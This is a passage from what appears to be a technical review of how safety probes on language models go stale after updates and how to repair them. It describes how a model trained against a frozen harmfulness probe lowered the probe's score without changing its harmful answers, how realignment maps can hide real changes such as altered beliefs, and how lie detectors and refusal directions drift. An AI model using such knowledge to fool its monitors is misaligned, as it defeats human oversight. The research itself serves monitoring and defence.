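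g = ½[(1 − h) + d]

of the examples. In one of Jayabahu's tests, Llama lied 11.8% of the time when told to be honest and 68.8% when told to deceive, so g was 78.5%. At 95% agreement, a developer needs about 500 examples to expect 25 disagreements, and at 99% about 2,500. If the model always obeys, there are none, and no amount of data from those prompts will show whether the probe detects lies or instructions.

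## Trials of repair and prevention

Brain–computer interfaces let paralysed people move a cursor or speak by decoding brain activity recorded by implanted electrodes. The electrodes pick up different neurons over time, so users regularly have to stop and recalibrate the decoder. Neuroscientists have tried several methods to keep an old decoder working, and some of these methods also apply to probes.

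### Realigning brain recordings

In *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024) studied two people with the method that Gallego and colleagues had used in monkeys. The participants imagined reaching for targets on a screen, one on 143 days over a period of 1,106 days and the other on 73 days over 871. The researchers reduced each day's neural activity to 10 shared patterns, then used linear maps to match the patterns of every pair of days.

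In one of the first participant's two recorded brain areas, decoders trained on one day identified the target on another day 34.6% of the time without this alignment and 63.7% with it, where chance was 25%. In the other area, accuracy rose from 35.4% to 51.2%. In the second participant, who had eight targets instead of four, it rose from 25.5% to 45.8%. Reducing the activity to 10 patterns without aligning them did not improve accuracy, so the gain came from the alignment. But Bashford and colleagues used complete recordings from both days, with equal numbers of trials for each target, and did not test the method in real time.

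Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, looked for a method that works during ordinary use, when the user's intended target is unknown. In 73 sessions over five years with one participant, they found two problems that resemble the shifted scores and the rotated signal described at the start. First, the neurons' average activity shifted, which pushed the cursor steadily in one direction. Within two weeks this push was typically 79% as strong as the user's own effort. Subtracting the new averages corrects this shift, but it does not correct the second problem, a change in the neurons' preferred directions. The angle between decoders fitted in different sessions grew to about 71°, compared with 41° within a session.

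One method rotates each new day's main activity patterns onto the old ones. Wilson and colleagues instead infer from the cursor's path which target the user was probably aiming for, and retrain the decoder on those guesses, giving more weight to the more probable ones. For a single pair of days the two methods did about equally well, but both failed if the days were far apart, so long-term use requires repeated recalibration. In simulations, the rotation method's errors built up with each repetition, while the target-inference method kept working. The participant then used the target-inference method to control a cursor for a month without supervised retraining.

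Developers of language models can avoid some of this build-up by keeping the original weights and mapping every new version directly to them. Brain researchers can't do the same, because they can't make new recordings from a brain as it was a year ago.

Neuroscientists also have a way to decide when to recalibrate. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* describes a measure of drift that needs no labels. Its correlation with changes in cursor control was 0.93 over 142 days in one participant and 0.72 over 28 days in another.

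### Mapping new activations onto old ones

To repair a probe in this way after a model update, a developer runs unlabelled prompts x through both versions and finds the matrix A that minimises

Σ‖Aφ′(x) − φ(x)‖²

Here φ(x) is the old activation and φ′(x) is the new one. The developer then applies the old probe to the mapped activation Aφ′(x). If the update only rotated the activations, so that φ′ = Qφ, the best map is A = Q⁻¹, and the probe gives exactly its old scores. If the update also added a constant vector, the map needs a constant term.

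Duan tested label-free maps after three of the fine-tunes, using a separate map for each combination of model, update and layer. The tests covered 216 cases, which varied by model, monitor, update, layer and training sample. In 105 cases the probe had not lost enough accuracy to need repair, and the maps repaired the probe in all of the other 111.

A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC. This was a lenient criterion, and the privacy and harmfulness probes regained nearly all of the loss or more. The privacy probe had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and the map brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The harmfulness probe returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. The privacy probe was repaired in 51 of 54 cases, but the refusal probe, which had seldom gone stale, was repaired in only 9 of 54.

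Duan ran two controls. One replaced the fitted map with a random rotation, and the other fitted a map to shuffled pairs, which matched the new activation for one prompt with the old activation for another. Both made the probes much worse. The repair therefore depends on real correspondence between the two versions, not just on passing activations through some matrix. Duan also used separate prompts to fit the maps and test the probes.

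A linear map can even connect models from different training runs. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between models of different sizes from the same family. When a probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model was applied to mapped activations from the 160-million-parameter one, it was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer was less consistent for steering vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in another language, which worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

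### What a map can hide

A map fitted to make new activations resemble old ones may also remove a real change in the model. The mathematics makes this concern precise. Applying the old probe w to a mapped activation gives

w·Aφ′(x) = (Aᵀw)·φ′(x)

so the repair amounts to a new probe with weights Aᵀw. With the least-squares fit above, these are the weights that best predict the old probe's scores, w·φ(x), from the new activations. In other words, realignment trains a new probe to imitate the old one on the old model.

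For some monitors, the developer wants to preserve the old scores. A prompt that asks for help with a cyberattack is still harmful after an update, so the old scores remain good targets. A truth probe, however, should follow the model's own representation of what is true. After training by Nutter and colleagues, Qwen3 14B assigned a 55% probability to Harry Potter being real, and a probe that imitated the old scores would not detect this.

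A linear map could conceal such a change. Suppose the old probe scores real people +1 and fictional wizards −1, and the update makes the model represent the wizards as real, so their new score s′ is +1. Suppose also that the new activations have an entry k that is 1 for text about wizards and 0 for everything else. Then s′ − 2k equals the old score for every prompt. If the fitting prompts include some about wizards, least squares will find this formula, and the repaired probe will still score wizards −1 even though the model now represents them as real.

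If those prompts never mention wizards, k is always 0 during fitting. A method that favors small weights will then give k no weight, and the change will remain visible. Developers should therefore exclude any subject that the update was meant to change from the fitting prompts. This does not help with unintended changes or with changes that affect every subject.

Checks on labelled data can find these failures if the labels describe what the monitor is meant to detect. For a monitor that detects a property of the text, such as harmful intent, a developer can leave whole topics out when fitting the map, then use labelled prompts on those topics to measure AUROC and the error rates at the old threshold. This would reveal whether the map had learned to predict the old scores from the topic.

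A monitor meant to detect something about the model, such as whether it is lying, needs labels based on the updated model's behaviour. The most informative examples are those where the old and new versions behave differently. If a repaired probe still matches the old version's behaviour on these examples, its output does not reflect the change.

Duan's trial could not have detected this problem, because all four monitors used labels that describe the prompt. Even the refusal monitor separated unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar, whether or not the model refused them. The trial is good evidence for realigning monitors of harmful prompts or personal information, but weak evidence for realigning a lie detector.

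A repaired probe can also be correct even though the model's behaviour has become less safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examined models that refused less often after fine-tuning on harmless data. In the middle and late layers, the refusal signal still grew as before, but the compliance signal appeared earlier and grew stronger. Copying activations between models traced the lost refusals to the late layers, which determine which of the two signals controls the response. A probe that reads only the refusal signal might therefore give normal readings on a model that has stopped refusing.

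### Refitting and recalibration

A probe refitted on new labels is not tied to the old model's scores, so it can follow a real change. In Duan's tests, refitting recovered about as much AUROC as realignment did, so accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer either. Refitting takes more work because someone has to label the examples, and the new probe can pick up a new correlate of the property. Realignment needs no labels, but it keeps any correlate that the old probe relied on. Developers who can collect a few hundred labels could use both methods and examine the cases where the two probes disagree.

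When only the scores have shifted, moving the threshold may be enough. If every score in the Gaussian example falls by 1.5, resetting the threshold so that it again flags 7% of harmless prompts raises recall from 50% back to 93%. This requires only harmless prompts, which developers have plenty of.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports a test of adjusting a probe's threshold while keeping its weights fixed, on models that had lost their refusals. In a stricter version of the test, the researchers excluded prompts that could have appeared in the fine-tuning data and used separate sets of prompts to fit the probe, set the threshold and measure the result. The frozen probe's AUROC was between 0.824 and 0.942, depending on the layer and the training run. A classifier that used only the wording of the prompts reached 0.813. At the low end of that range, adjusting the threshold would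 therefore restore a probe that does little better than a classifier based on wording alone.

### Updating a probe while the model trains against it

Repair becomes harder when the training objective includes the probe's own score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares three ways of handling the probe in that situation: freezing it, continuing to train it after every change to the model, or fitting a new one from scratch after each change.

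They started with two models that comply with harmful requests. One was Mistral 7B, which has little safety training, and the other was a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed. At each of 50 steps, the model answered 8 harmful and 8 harmless prompts, and a probe scored every token of its answers. Training minimised the average of

max(0, 1 + w·h + b)

over the tokens, where h is the token's activation, plus a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary text.

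This loss gives every token that scores above −1 the same push along −w, regardless of content. With a frozen probe, the model can therefore lower the loss by shifting all of its activations in that direction without changing its answers, and this is largely what happened. The loss fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Updating the probe after each step moves its boundary back between the two classes, so a uniform shift does not keep the loss low.

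Harmfulness fell substantially with updated probes, and fitting from scratch worked about as well as continuing to train the same probe. The method also raised Qwen3 14B's honesty score on questions that pressure it to lie, from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes that all had to be satisfied. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following stayed close to the original.

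To measure how well harmfulness could still be monitored, the researchers fitted a new linear probe to every layer of the trained models and reported the best one:

| Probe used in training | Mistral 7B, AUROC of new probe | Llama 3 8B, AUROC of new probe |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Refitted from scratch | 0.88 | 0.90 |

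Training against a set of 16 non-linear probes lowered these figures slightly, to between 0.84 and 0.87. For dishonesty in Qwen, new probes reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 originally. But the updated probes rotated by up to about 90° during training, so a developer would have good reason to refit any separate monitor fitted beforehand. Reporting the best layer can also overstate how well a monitor performs if it always reads the same layer. In the runs that refitted the probe from scratch, some later layers became harder to monitor.

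These figures come from a fixed set of harmful and harmless texts. They show that the models still distinguish such texts when processing them, but are weaker evidence that a probe would catch a trained model that was producing harmful text itself and avoiding detection.

The harmfulness training also had a drawback that the benchmarks do not measure. The selected models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Instead, they often changed the subject or produced broken text, particularly Mistral. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas and called it a "bomb dish".

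### Protecting the refusal direction

Developers can also try to prevent the signal from moving in the first place. Du and colleagues, who had observed refusal directions drifting during fine-tuning, added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = task loss + α Σ |r·x − r·x₀|

Here r is the original model's refusal direction, x is the current activation for a token of the training answer, and x₀ is the original model's activation for the same token. The sum covers all layers. A moderate α throughout training helped somewhat. A large α made the model safer but reduced what it learned. Because the direction drifts fastest early in training, the next version used a large α only at the beginning, followed by ordinary training. The final version added 1,000 safety examples.

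Each entry below gives the share of attacks that succeeded, followed by accuracy on 500 reasoning questions.

| Training | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 3, 8B | Qwen2, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6%, 42% | 6%, 74% | 19%, 63% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61%, 66% | 71%, 77% | 69%, 75% |
| Moderate penalty throughout | 29%, 66% | 63%, 76% | 36%, 75% |
| Large penalty at the start | 20%, 66% | 38%, 77% | 34%, 76% |
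| Large penalty at the start, plus safety examples | 13%, 67% | 9%, 76% | 18%, 76% |

The differences in accuracy between the fine-tuned models are within the noise, so the best version lost no measurable task accuracy, although it takes longer to train. Part of the improvement came from the safety examples, which reduced successful attacks on Llama 2 to 35% even without a penalty. The penalty also made the refusal direction drift less, which should help a frozen probe along that direction, but Du and colleagues evaluated the model's answers, not a probe's accuracy.

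Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect several directions at once. Their method leaves the model's weights alone and learns small edits δ to the activations at chosen layers. It penalises

‖Pδ‖²

where P projects an edit onto the subspace that the original model uses for refusal. If the penalty reaches zero, a probe whose direction lies in that subspace gives the same score before and after the edit, because w·(h + δ) = w·h. This protects neither probes for other properties nor, necessarily, later layers, which compute new activations from the edited ones.

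After Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on 10 harmful examples with ordinary LoRA, 68–75% of attacks on them succeeded. With Asif and Amiri's method, at most 3% did, but accuracy on mathematics, science and general instructions was 6 to 10 percentage points lower than with LoRA. The harmful examples would not have taught the models mathematics, so the lower accuracy probably reflects damage to existing abilities more than a failure to learn new ones.

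For a model that has already lost refusals, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, edit the weights using the original model's refusal direction r, scaled to length 1. If a weight matrix used to output h, it now outputs

h + α(r·Πh)r

where Π keeps only the part of h that lies in the directions most active on harmful prompts. The edit therefore amplifies whatever refusal signal remains, and should do little on harmless prompts.

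Chhabra and colleagues tested the edit on five public models fine-tuned by other developers for medicine, law or finance. The success rate of one attack, which automatically searches for a string of text that makes the model comply, fell from 36% to 0% and from 66% to 1% on the two Gemma 2 models. The three Llama 2 models improved less, from 31% to 6%, 66% to 43% and 62% to 47%. Scores on each model's specialist subject changed by between −2 and +3 percentage points, and wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 1.3 points. The largest loss on a general benchmark was 5 points. Scores on long conversations rose on some measures and fell on others, but were too low to be informative. The strength of the edit had to be tuned for each model.

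Recomputing a steering vector after every model update does not always help. In a preliminary test that edited whole weight matrices in the medical Llama model, the original model's direction reduced the attack's success rate from 31% to 4%, while the fine-tuned model's own direction reduced it only to 25%. Chhabra and colleagues traced the difference to selectivity, because the original direction responded much more to harmful prompts than to harmless ones at the token just before the answer.

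### Repair when only the context changes

Realignment and all three methods for protecting refusal use the original model as a reference. No equivalent reference exists when the context changes, because context is supposed to change some activations, as in the earlier example of the children playing in water. A developer could run the same question with and without the preceding conversation and fit a map from the first set of activations to the second, but this map would erase legitimate changes along with any error. It might also work only for the conversation used to fit it.

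Fitting the probe on labelled examples from varied contexts addresses the problem more directly, but results so far are mixed. Adding opposite-day examples to the training data did not stop Gemma's truth probe from reversing on the topic of chakras, while von Klinski and colleagues' probe held up under most personas with false beliefs. Combining token scores over short windows keeps the signal from being diluted in long inputs, and activation capping limits movement away from the assistant persona, but neither restores a probe whose direction has changed meaning. Resetting the threshold using harmless text of the same length, language or style corrects only a shift in scores.

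Wilson and colleagues' method for cursors may be a better guide than realignment for repairing probes, because it takes its labels from what the user goes on to do. A developer could similarly have a second language model label finished conversations and refit the probe on those labels. The probe would then also learn the second model's mistakes, including any tendency to miss the cases the probe is meant to catch.
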